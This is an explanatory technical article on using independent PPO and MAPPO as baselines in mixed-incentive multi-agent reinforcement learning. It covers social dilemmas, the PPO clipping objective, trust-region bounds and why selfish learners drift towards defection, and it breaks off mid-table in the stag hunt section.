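# Independent PPO and MAPPO as baselines in mixed-incentive multi-agent reinforcement learning

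## Mixed-incentive games, PPO and the purpose of a baseline

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes something, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. In a team task, all agents receive the same reward. In the harder, mixed-incentive case, each agent has its own reward, and the group does best only if its members give up some individual gain. Researchers have proposed many methods for this case, and they usually compare new ones with two simple algorithms, independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). Both extend proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training a single agent.

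### General-sum games and social dilemmas

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) define in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The game has N players and a set of states. In state s, player i receives only a partial view, oⁱ = O(s, i), and picks an action aⁱ from its own set. Given the joint action a = (a¹, …, aᴺ), the transition function T(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state, and player i receives a reward rⁱ(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action.

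A policy πⁱ(aⁱ | oⁱ) gives the probability of each action for each observation. A player's return is the sum of its rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value; γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Each player maximises its expected return,

Vⁱ = E[ r₀ⁱ + γ r₁ⁱ + γ² r₂ⁱ + … ].

This quantity depends on every player's policy, because the actions of co-players (the other agents in the same game) affect both the transitions and the rewards. The definition allows any relationship between the players' reward functions. The game is fully cooperative if all the reward functions are identical, and purely competitive if the rewards always cancel out. In a general-sum game, also called mixed-incentive or mixed-motive, the rewards neither always agree nor always cancel out.

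A social dilemma is a general-sum game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine test environments, make this precise with conditions that they take from earlier work. Let C(k) be the average payoff of the cooperators when k of the N players cooperate, and D(k) the average payoff of the defectors. Then:

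1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N) > D(0).
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited, that is, being a cooperator among defectors.
3. Fear or greed holds, or both. Under fear, defecting pays more than cooperating when few co-players cooperate. Under greed, it pays more when many do.

The third condition can be checked by comparing a single player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting. If k co-players cooperate, the player earns C(k+1) by cooperating and D(k) by defecting. A Schelling diagram plots both payoffs against k. Fear appears as a defection curve that lies above the cooperation curve when k is small, and greed as one that lies above it when k is large.

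The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. The calculations below use it with the payoffs from one of Guo and colleagues' environments. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the co-player does, a player gains 2 by switching from cooperation to defection, and the switch costs the co-player 4. The group total falls from 6 to 4 to 2 as the number of defectors rises. Players have a reason to defect out of greed (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator) and out of fear (1 instead of −1 against a defector). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, add a further condition for such games, that twice the payoff of mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the exploiter's and the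 victim's payoffs. Here 6 exceeds 4, so two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. The paper also describes two neighbouring games, Chicken, where only greed tempts players to defect, and Stag Hunt, where only fear does.

If the two players meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing its own action alone. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet repeatedly, and a policy can base its action on what happened in earlier rounds. If the co-player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, steady cooperation has a discounted return of 3/(1−γ). Defection yields 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation therefore does at least as well when γ is 1/2 or more. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so repetition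 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that learning will find it.

### Four test environments

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action. Leibo and colleagues argued that in real dilemmas cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour. They introduced sequential social dilemmas, Markov games in which agents must learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. Four such games recur in the literature on IPPO and MAPPO. All four take place on a grid, and each agent sees only the area around it. The rules described below are those used in SocialJax.

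In Coins, two players collect coins, each equally likely to be either player's colour. Collecting any coin gives the collector a reward of 1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Two players who take every coin they reach therefore average zero, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes a version in which the other player loses only 1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

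In Clean Up, seven players each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick, and apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up steadily, and removing it takes time away from picking and earns no reward. With the agents Guo and colleagues trained, at least three had to clean before any apples grew.

Commons Harvest also gives a reward of 1 per apple, but its apples regrow only near other apples. A picked apple regrows with probability 0.025 per step if at least three others remain nearby, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and never if none remain, so taking a patch's last apple destroys the patch permanently. The Open version has no internal walls. In Closed, one player can defend a room of apples, and in Partnership, defending a room takes two players.

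In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron ore alone for a reward of 1. Gold ore gives each miner a reward of 8, but only if two to four players mine it within three steps of one another.

Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each game by mixing cooperators, which they trained on the group's total payoff, with defectors, which they trained on their own individual payoffs. The diagrams showed fear in Coins and the three versions of Commons Harvest, greed in Clean Up, and mainly greed in Coop Mining. These labels depend on the policies from a particular training run as well as on the game, so different training could change them.

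### From the policy gradient to PPO

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. A policy-gradient method lets the agent act, records what happened, and then moves θ along an estimate of the form

g = average over steps t of [ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Aₜ ].

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The second factor, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

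Estimating the advantage is the critic's job. The critic is a second network, V, which predicts the discounted reward still to come and which the agent needs only during training. (Many papers, among them *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), call the critic's prediction a "baseline" because the algorithm subtracts it from the return; that sense has nothing to do with baselines as algorithms for comparison.) After each step one can compute an error,

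δₜ = rₜ + γ V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ).

If the critic predicted 2, the agent then received 1, and the critic again predicts 2, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 1 + 1.98 − 2 = 0.98: the step went better than expected. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the present and future errors with shrinking weights:

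Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the first error, which keeps the noise low but lets the critic's mistakes bias the policy update. At λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual rewards minus the first prediction. This estimate is free of that bias but much noisier.

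In a social dilemma, the discount affects how much an agent takes delayed harm into account. Effects much more than 1/(1−γ) steps ahead contribute almost nothing to the estimate, and at γ = 0.99 that horizon is 100 steps. Harvest episodes in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues last 1,000 steps. An apple lost 500 steps from now has a weight below 0.01, so the late damage barely affects the estimate for an agent that strips a patch early, even where it reduces that agent's own reward.

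PPO addresses another problem. Collecting experience is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but with the plain objective this often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximise a clipped objective:

L(θ) = average over steps t of min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aₜ ).

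ρₜ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, so it starts at 1. The first term, ρₜAₜ, is the ordinary policy-gradient objective, corrected for the change of policy. In the second term, the clip function leaves ρₜ unchanged between 1−ε and 1+ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearest end point. The minimum selects the lower of the two terms.

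Suppose ε = 0.2 and the probability of an action with advantage 2 has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, so that ρ = 1.4. The unclipped term is 2.8 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the probability rises further, so this sample contributes no gradient once the probability passes 0.6. If the advantage is −2 with the same ratio, the terms are −2.8 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped −2.8, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore ignores a change in the ratio beyond the clipping range when it would improve the objective, but counts it when it makes the objective worse. The ratio can still exceed 1.2, because updates from other samples change the same network.

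Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The full algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, computes the advantages, and makes several passes over the data to update the policy. During those passes it also trains the critic to reduce its squared prediction error, and it usually adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

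### Independent PPO and MAPPO

Independent PPO applies this procedure to each agent separately. Agent i's policy and critic both take only agent i's observations as input, and co-players count as part of the environment. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) presented the method under this name and tested it on 16 StarCraft II combat maps, in which a team of units fights the game's built-in opponent. On several hard maps it beat QMIX, a leading method that learns a joint value function for the whole team. All agents in that study shared a team reward and network weights, so "independent" described the critic's input and the treatment of co-players, not separate interests. In work on social dilemmas, the name more often means the same update with each agent trained on its own payoff.

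During training, MAPPO gives the critic information from all agents, or the full state of the game. Each policy still takes only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act separately afterwards. The standard reference is Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had already compared IPPO with an earlier algorithm also called MAPPO. Yu and colleagues wanted to show that well-configured PPO is a strong baseline, rather than to propose a new method. They ran both MAPPO and IPPO on four cooperative benchmarks, always with a common reward, and listed the absence of non-cooperative tasks as a limitation of their study.

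### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an algorithm that researchers run alongside a new method for comparison. Its first use is as an experimental control. Suppose a method adds a fairness bonus to each agent's reward and otherwise trains with IPPO. The difference between its score and IPPO's measures the effect of the bonus only if everything else is the same, including the critic, network sharing, settings, amount of experience and co-players. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this rule with a new way of sampling stored experience. Researchers should add it to algorithm X and compare the result with plain X, then do the same with algorithm Y. Comparing the modified X with plain Y reveals little about the sampling method, because X and Y also differ in other ways.

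A baseline should differ from the method only in the component being tested, and this rule is easy to break without noticing. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward and compared the result with A3C, the actor-critic algorithm their method builds on. Their method also lets agents observe a running average of every player's reward, so a strict control would be an A3C agent with that observation but no penalty. Likewise, a comparison of MAPPO with IPPO isolates the effect of the centralised critic only when both train on the same reward.

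A baseline can also serve as a competitor, to help practitioners choose an algorithm, and it should then have the best settings anyone can find. Patterson and colleagues warn that inventors spend months tuning their own method and far less time on its rivals. In their example, a simple learner easily beat a well-known algorithm that still had settings from another task, but lost its lead once they retuned the older algorithm. Something similar happened early on with MAPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, taking their MAPPO figures from earlier work, listed a median win rate of 0% on the StarCraft map *corridor* after ten million steps, against 80% for IPPO. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won at least 98% of games on that map within the same number of steps. The two implementations differ in more than their tuning, but a reader of the first comparison alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion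 about centralised critics.

The third role of a baseline is to provide a lower bound that gives the scores a scale. Patterson and colleagues recommend such calibration baselines, for instance a random policy, together with an upper reference from an algorithm that has information or resources the others lack. In a social dilemma, IPPO trained on individual rewards commonly provides the lower bound, which is the score that selfish learning reaches, and IPPO trained on the common reward provides a reference near the top. Neither is a strict bound. In Commons Harvest, for example, agents that pick apples at random could in principle outscore skilled selfish agents, because random agents harvest too inefficiently to empty the patches.

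Many papers use one run of IPPO for all three roles, but their requirements conflict. A control must share the new method's settings, whereas a competitor needs its own best settings, because a learning rate or batch size chosen for the new method is rarely the best one for plain IPPO.

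## The independent PPO update and what its guarantee covers

IPPO's training loop is the same whatever role it plays in a comparison. Suppose N agents share an environment, each with its own policy, critic and reward. One iteration for agent i runs as follows.

1. All agents play together for a fixed number of steps, each following its current policy. Agent i records its observations, its actions, the probability its policy gave to each action, and its rewards.
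2. Agent i computes its advantages with GAE, using only its own rewards and its own critic's predictions.
3. Agent i forms PPO's probability ratio for each action it recorded. The co-players' probabilities do not appear.
4. Agent i improves its policy on the clipped objective, in one or more passes over the batch, and trains its critic on the same data. Every other agent does likewise with its own records of the same episodes.
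5. The agents discard the batch and return to step 1 with their new policies.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran this loop with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and a clipping range of ε = 0.2. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and limited how far the critic's predictions could move in one iteration (value clipping). Their agents used the team's reward in step 2, whereas work on social dilemmas usually uses each agent's own payoff.

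The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section makes the loop concrete. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the two agents cooperate in a single round. Agent 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = 3p₁p₂ − p₁(1−p₂) + 5(1−p₁)p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂) = 1 − 2p₁ + 4p₂.

Agent 2's payoff is the same with the subscripts swapped. Each agent's payoff therefore falls by 2 per unit increase in its own cooperation probability and rises by 4 per unit increase in its co-player's.

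Suppose both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.5. Each earns 2 on average, and an accurate critic predicts 2. The average advantage is then −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting, so both agents shift towards defection. With ε = 0.2 and a large batch, the clipped objective peaks when the probability of defection reaches 0.6. If both agents take enough gradient steps to reach the peak, each cooperates with probability 0.4 and earns 1 − 0.8 + 1.6 = 1.8 on average.

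### Where non-stationarity enters

If the co-players keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its reward and next-state probabilities for each action are averages over the co-players' possible actions. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call this problem the player's induced Markov decision process, the single-agent counterpart of a Markov game. Single-agent theory applies to it unchanged. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore updates one agent while freezing the others, so that a single-agent improvement bound holds for that update.

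IPPO's agents all update at step 4, so the averages that define each agent's problem change when its co-players update. This non-stationarity of independent learning affects the loop in two places. Within an iteration, each agent evaluates its new policy on data from co-players whose policies are about to change. Between iterations, the critic lags behind. In the example, both critics still predict 2 after the average payoff has fallen to 1.8, so outcomes look 0.2 worse than they are. Normalizing the advantages removes an error that is the same in every state, but in a game with many states the error differs from state to state and distorts the comparison between actions.

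Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that clipping makes IPPO robust to changes in the other agents' policies, because if each policy can move only a little per iteration, each agent's environment also changes only a little. They tested this by removing components of the algorithm on six StarCraft maps. Without either policy or value clipping, IPPO becomes a variant of independent actor-critic, an older algorithm, and it performed poorly on all six maps. Policy clipping was essential. Adding value clipping helped on some maps, such as *corridor*, and made little difference on others.

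The unclipped version still did not match IPPO when its learning rate was lowered, so clipping does not help merely by slowing learning down. This result does not establish that non-stationarity was the problem, however. Clipping also made PPO work on the single-agent robotics tasks described earlier, where no other agents were learning, and the ablation did not measure how much each agent's environment shifted.

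### The trust-region bound

PPO descends from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method with a proven lower bound on the return of an updated policy:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4ξγα² / (1−γ)².

J is the expected return. L estimates the new policy's return using the states that the old policy visited. ξ is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. (Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, so with two actions it is the change in the probability of either.) The predicted gain in L grows in proportion to α and the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough step in a direction that increases L always increases J. PPO uses clipping to keep α small with little computation.

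*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) shows why this guarantee fails for separate ratios. The proof assumes that the probability of the next state, given the agent's observation and action, is the same before and after the update, but it changes when co-players also update. One remedy, which restores the single-agent guarantee for a team with one shared reward, is to clip the joint policy's ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios. Clipping each ratio separately can allow a much larger change in the joint policy. If ten agents each reach a ratio of 1.2, the joint ratio is about 6.2.

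For separate ratios, Sun and colleagues derived a new bound. They imagined switching the agents from old to new policies one at a time, so that the total shift in agent k's environment becomes a sum of N shifts, each due to a single agent. In slightly simplified notation, the result is

Jₖ(new) − Jₖ(old) ≥ 1/(1−γ) × [ Σⱼ Uₖ(j) − 2Nγξα / (1−γ) ].

- Jₖ(new) − Jₖ(old) is the change in agent k's expected return after all N agents have updated.
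- Uₖ(j) estimates what agent j's update adds to agent k's return. It averages (ρʲ − 1) times an advantage over data from the old policies, where ρʲ is agent j's ratio. The sum runs over all agents, including k.
- α is now the sum over all N agents of the average total variation distance between old and new policy.
- ξ again limits the size of the advantages.

The penalty depends on the combined change in all agents' policies, so the clipping range should shrink as the number of agents grows. If agent j's ratios stay between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, its average total variation is at most ε, so the total for N agents is at most Nε. With ε = 0.2, this bound is 0.4 for two agents. Ten agents would need ε = 0.04 to keep the same bound.

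Sun and colleagues' StarCraft experiments support the direction of this advice. At a fixed ε of 0.1, the summed total variation grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. On the four maps where they compared clipping ranges, ε = 0.1 gave the best returns. Training stalled early at 0.5 and 1.0, especially for teams of 10 and 27, and teams of five and eight barely improved at 0.01. Clipping enforces the limit only loosely. Some ratios exceeded 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and some reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3, and the spread widened with more passes over the data.

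Dividing the allowed change equally among agents is probably not the best approach. On the maps with 10 and 27 agents, clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) illustrates a possible reason with a four-agent game in which the top reward requires everyone to choose the same action. Early in training, some agents receive a strong signal to change and others almost none, so a uniform limit holds back the agents that could make progress, while the rest leave their share unused.

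The inequality limits how much an update can hurt, but at ordinary settings it cannot guarantee that the update helps. Each Uₖ(j) is at most 2ξ times agent j's contribution to α, so the sum is at most 2ξα. The penalty is Nγ/(1−γ) times that maximum, or 198 times it for two agents and γ = 0.99, so the right-hand side cannot be positive. The bound is loose because the proof uses the constant ξ in place of a factor that shrinks as the update gets smaller. Keeping that factor would make the penalty quadratic in the size of the update, as in the single-agent bound.

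Other researchers have also doubted that the matter is settled, even for teams. Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, pointed out that each IPPO agent's objective averages over its co-players' old behaviour, so improving all the objectives at once may not improve the joint policy. They knew of an earlier version of Sun and colleagues' analysis but still described IPPO as lacking a theoretical guarantee. In their alternative, each agent optimises a separate term of a bound on the team's return, and this beat IPPO on most of their cooperative tasks. But the bound has the same weakness. Its penalty includes the square root of a divergence between old and new policies, and with the theorem's constants that term always outweighs the largest possible gain. The algorithm Su and Lu ran replaces those constants with adjustable coefficients, so its good results support the algorithm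 more than the theorem.

### Where shared reward enters

Sun and colleagues assume that the team shares a single reward, and they need this assumption to get from the inequality to the algorithm. To raise agent k's return, all N agents should maximise Σⱼ Uₖ(j), the sum of their effects on agent k. IPPO instead has each agent j maximise Uⱼ(j), the effect of its own update on its own return. Because a shared reward makes Uₖ(j) and Uⱼ(j) equal, the agents maximise the sum by each maximising its own term. If agents have individual rewards, the two quantities differ and can have opposite signs.

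This is easy to miss because the paper's notation evaluates agent j's ratio at agent k's observation and action, as though the agents were interchangeable. When agents have different rewards, Uₖ(j) has to refer to agent j's own action and its effect on agent k, so this section uses it that way.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff formula gives the two effects on agent 1 as U₁(1), which is −2 times the change in p₁, and U₁(2), which is +4 times the change in p₂. A single round has no later states, so the penalty disappears and the sum of the two effects is exact. If both agents lower their cooperation probability by d, agent 1's own objective predicts a gain of 2d, but the co-player's change lowers agent 1's payoff by 4d, for a net loss of 2d. The same is true for agent 2.

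A smaller clipping range shrinks the step without changing its direction. The table shows one iteration from a cooperation probability of 0.5, assuming both agents reach the maximum of their clipped objectives.

| Clipping range ε | Cooperation after the update | Payoff predicted by each agent's objective | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
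| 0.05 | 0.475 | 2.05 | 1.95 |

Non-stationarity does not cause the loss either. The −2 does not depend on p₂, so an agent that knew its co-player's next policy in advance would compute the same gradient and make the same update. The loss occurs because each agent's objective omits the +4, which is the effect of its cooperation on the other agent's payoff. If both agents train on the total payoff, u₁ + u₂ = 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂, the same algorithm with ε = 0.2 raises cooperation to 0.6 and each agent's payoff to 2.2.

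The same pattern of signs can occur in a game with many steps. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) analyses InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk. The paper proves that, starting from no spending, for some parameter values every company's gradient on its own capital is negative while some gradients of the collective outcome are positive.

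### Theory for games with separate interests

Guarantees for independent learners with different rewards exist, but mostly for simpler algorithms related to PPO, and they concern Nash equilibria instead of returns. The clearest results are for Markov potential games. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines these as games with a single function Φ, the potential, that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. Each agent's return is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. If every agent follows the gradient of its own return, the agents together perform gradient ascent on Φ. The paper proves that they come within any chosen error of a Nash equilibrium, in a number of iterations proportional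 to 1/error² with exact gradients and 1/error⁶ with sampled ones.

The paper studies whether learning can have guarantees in settings where cooperation is desirable. But the prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game, with Φ = −2p₁ − 2p₂, so the theorem holds there and guarantees progress towards mutual defection. In the worked example, Φ rises from −2 to −1.6 while both payoffs fall from 2 to 1.8.

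Some results cover methods closer to PPO, which keeps each policy update small. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that a method closely related to TRPO converges to Nash equilibria if the step size is small enough. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) shows that when each update carries a penalty for moving far from the old policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of iterations needed grows with the square root of the number of agents. In earlier guarantees, it grew at least in proportion to the number of agents. The 2024 analysis assumes that each agent knows the exact average values of its actions, which PPO has to estimate.

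Outside potential games, the guarantees are local or partial. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) shows that the agents' gradients point back towards a strict Nash equilibrium when they are close to it. In a strict equilibrium, any agent that deviates alone lowers its own payoff. According to *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026), the stationary points of selfish gradient updates are exactly the Nash equilibria in a broad class of games that includes ordinary Markov games. Neither result implies that learning converges to an equilibrium from an arbitrary start. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) proves that suitably small updates converge to Nash equilibria under partial observation, but only in zero-sum games.

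Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, under a complexity assumption known as "ETH for PPAD", no polynomial-time algorithm can let independent learners compute accurate coarse correlated equilibria in every discounted general-sum game. These equilibria are a weaker target than Nash equilibria. They are distributions over joint behaviour from which no player gains by committing in advance to a different policy. Yorulmaz and colleagues also construct an algorithm that does converge, but slowly. Its guaranteed error after T episodes of H steps falls as T to the power −3/(3H+1), so with ten-step episodes, halving this bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. The hardness result concerns worst cases and is weak evidence about any one environment, but it explains why a general convergence theorem for IPPO is unlikely.

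The theory of PPO is incomplete even for a single agent. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) attributes the shortage of results to clipping, data reuse and bias in the objective that PPO optimises in place of the return. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) separates the errors due to the critic, policy drift, clipping and finite batches, and bounds how close one agent comes to a point where its gradient is zero. None of these results covers clipped PPO with several self-interested agents learning at once.

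### What IPPO still offers

The gap in the theory matters less to IPPO users than one might expect, because the algorithm has so few requirements. Agents need no access to their co-players' observations, rewards or policies, and exchange nothing during training. Yorulmaz and colleagues note that this suits large systems in which limits on bandwidth, delay or privacy rule out a central learner. By contrast, agents in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Li and He, 2020) keep their rewards private but must share probability ratios with their neighbours. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) guarantees steady improvement by updating the agents one after another, but its proof works only for cooperative games.

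IPPO also needs little compute, since its networks do not process the group's combined observations or actions. Clipping keeps most updates small. The algorithm works with any reward structure, so researchers can change the incentives in an experiment without modifying it. Against co-players that have stopped learning, it is ordinary PPO. These properties make it useful for studying what agents learn when each pursues its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs fall because both agents correctly follow their incentives, and a baseline for selfish learning should show that fall.

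## Where selfish updates end up: defection, safe choices and cycles

As the worked example showed, mutual defection is a correct result for selfish learners in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Only a change in the incentives would alter it.

IPPO can also do badly in games whose incentives allow a good outcome. Some games have several equilibria, and the agents may settle on one that is worse for all of them, even though they would have no selfish reason to leave the better one. In other games the policies cycle and never settle. Both are failures of optimisation. A low collective return can come from the game's incentives or from failed optimisation, so the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

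### Defection arrives before reciprocity

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating still earns a player 2 less than defecting in the current round. If the co-player ignores history, cooperating doesn't raise the player's later payoffs, so defecting gives a higher return at any discount factor.

A tit-for-tat co-player cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous action. One extra act of cooperation still lowers the player's immediate reward by 2, but the co-player then cooperates instead of defecting in the next round, which raises the player's reward in that round by 4, or 4γ after discounting. Cooperation therefore gives a higher return if 4γ > 2, or γ > 0.5. The threshold is the same for the co-player described earlier that never cooperates again after a defection.

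Most co-players reciprocate only partly. Let p be the probability that the co-player cooperates after the player cooperated, q the probability that it cooperates after the player defected, and r = p − q its reciprocity. An extra act of cooperation returns 4γr, which exceeds the 2 the player gives up only if γr > 0.5. At γ = 0.99, r must exceed about 0.505. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive the undiscounted version of this rule in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. If cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b, it is worthwhile when r exceeds c/b, which is 2/4 for the payoffs used here.

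Training starts far below that threshold. A newly initialised network usually gives similar probabilities to all actions whatever it observes, so p and q are both near 0.5 and r is near 0. Each agent then faces a co-player that effectively ignores history, and the agent's updates make cooperation less likely after every kind of history.

Some reciprocity does develop on the way down, but too little. The gradient formulas in Wolfe and Plotkin's paper make it possible to trace the path of two identical agents that start at p = q = 0.5 and follow exact gradients of their long-run average payoff. The pull on p is proportional to how often the co-player has just cooperated, and the pull on q to how often it has just defected. As defection becomes more common, q therefore falls faster than p and r rises. The path satisfies

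q² + (1 − p)² = 0.5,

so when q reaches 0, p is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Reciprocity never exceeds 0.29, and the incentive to defect never reverses.

Learning then stalls because both agents always defect. Neither observes a co-player that has just cooperated, so p stops changing for lack of data. An entropy bonus would keep some cooperation going, but an occasional cooperative act reduces the agent's reward by 2 and earns back only about 1.2 (4 × 0.99 × 0.29). To escape, both agents would have to become much more reciprocal together, and neither gains by changing first. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* points out more generally that, with entropy bonuses or centralised critics, each agent still optimises its own return.

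Experiments are consistent with this account. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ran plain policy gradients on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 100 random seeds, and 8% of the runs ended in cooperation. Correcting for how each agent's policy changes its co-player's learning raised this to 32%, while correcting for the agent's effect on its own future learning left it at 8%. They also ran IPPO with neural networks and γ = 0.99 on a version of the game, using 25 seeds, and it collapsed to defection. Every variant with a correction did too, so this test cannot rank the methods, but it illustrates that a discount factor far above the threshold is not enough to produce cooperation.

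Wolfe and Plotkin found that varying learning rates across a population can lead selfish agents to cooperate. They simulated 2,500 agents with random initial values of p and q, each following the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. When all agents shared one learning rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When learning rates were drawn at random from 0.01 to 0.39, the population converged on generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and, at these payoffs, cooperates about half the time after defection.

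In both cases q first collapsed to almost zero throughout the population. The difference was that slow learners still had a high p at that point, so the others had reciprocators to cooperate with. Giving all agents the same low learning rate from then on did not stop cooperation from emerging, while introducing varied rates only then did not rescue a population that had learned at one rate. Two-parameter policies and exact gradients are a long way from IPPO, however, and the effect needs numbers. With ten agents the outcomes were mixed. The researchers also found that adding noise to the gradients brought about cooperation in a large population with uniform rates, but not in an isolated pair. IPPO experiments on social dilemmas usually have between two and seven agents, all with the same learning rate, so they resemble the populations that defect. (Training with varied co-players is another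 route to cooperation.)

Whether defection in the repeated game counts as a failure depends on what the agents can observe. If their observations include earlier actions and γ is above 0.5, reciprocal cooperation is also an equilibrium and gives each player 3 per round instead of 1, so agents that defect have missed an outcome better for both. Without earlier actions in their observations, no policy can reciprocate, so defection is the correct selfish policy.

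### Safe choices in the stag hunt

Cooperation in a stag hunt needs no reciprocity. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) notes that joint hunting, the best outcome, is an equilibrium even when the game lasts one round. Cooperation is still difficult because a player who hunts a stag alone does badly. The payoffs below come from a family of games in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), with a payoff of −2 for the lone hunter.

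| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player hunts stag with probability s, hunting stag earns 4s − 2(1−s) on average and hunting hare earns 3s + (1−s). The difference is 4s − 3, so hunting stag earns more only if s is above 0.75.

Agents that start with uniform policies have s = 0.5. Stag then has an expected payoff of 1 and hare 2, so both agents move towards hare. If one PPO iteration with ε = 0.2 lowers each agent's probability of stag to 0.4, the disadvantage of stag grows from 1 to 1.4, and the next update moves them further towards hare. The average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.24 and ends at 1, although each agent would get 4 if both hunted stag.

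Here the incentive depends on the co-player's current policy, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each equilibrium therefore has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Two agents that follow exact gradients on their probabilities reach joint hunting if their starting values of s add up to more than twice the threshold. This basin shrinks as the lone hunter's payoff falls, as the table shows.

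| Lone hunter's payoff | Share of stag hunters above which stag pays | Starting points that lead to joint hunting |
|---|---|---|
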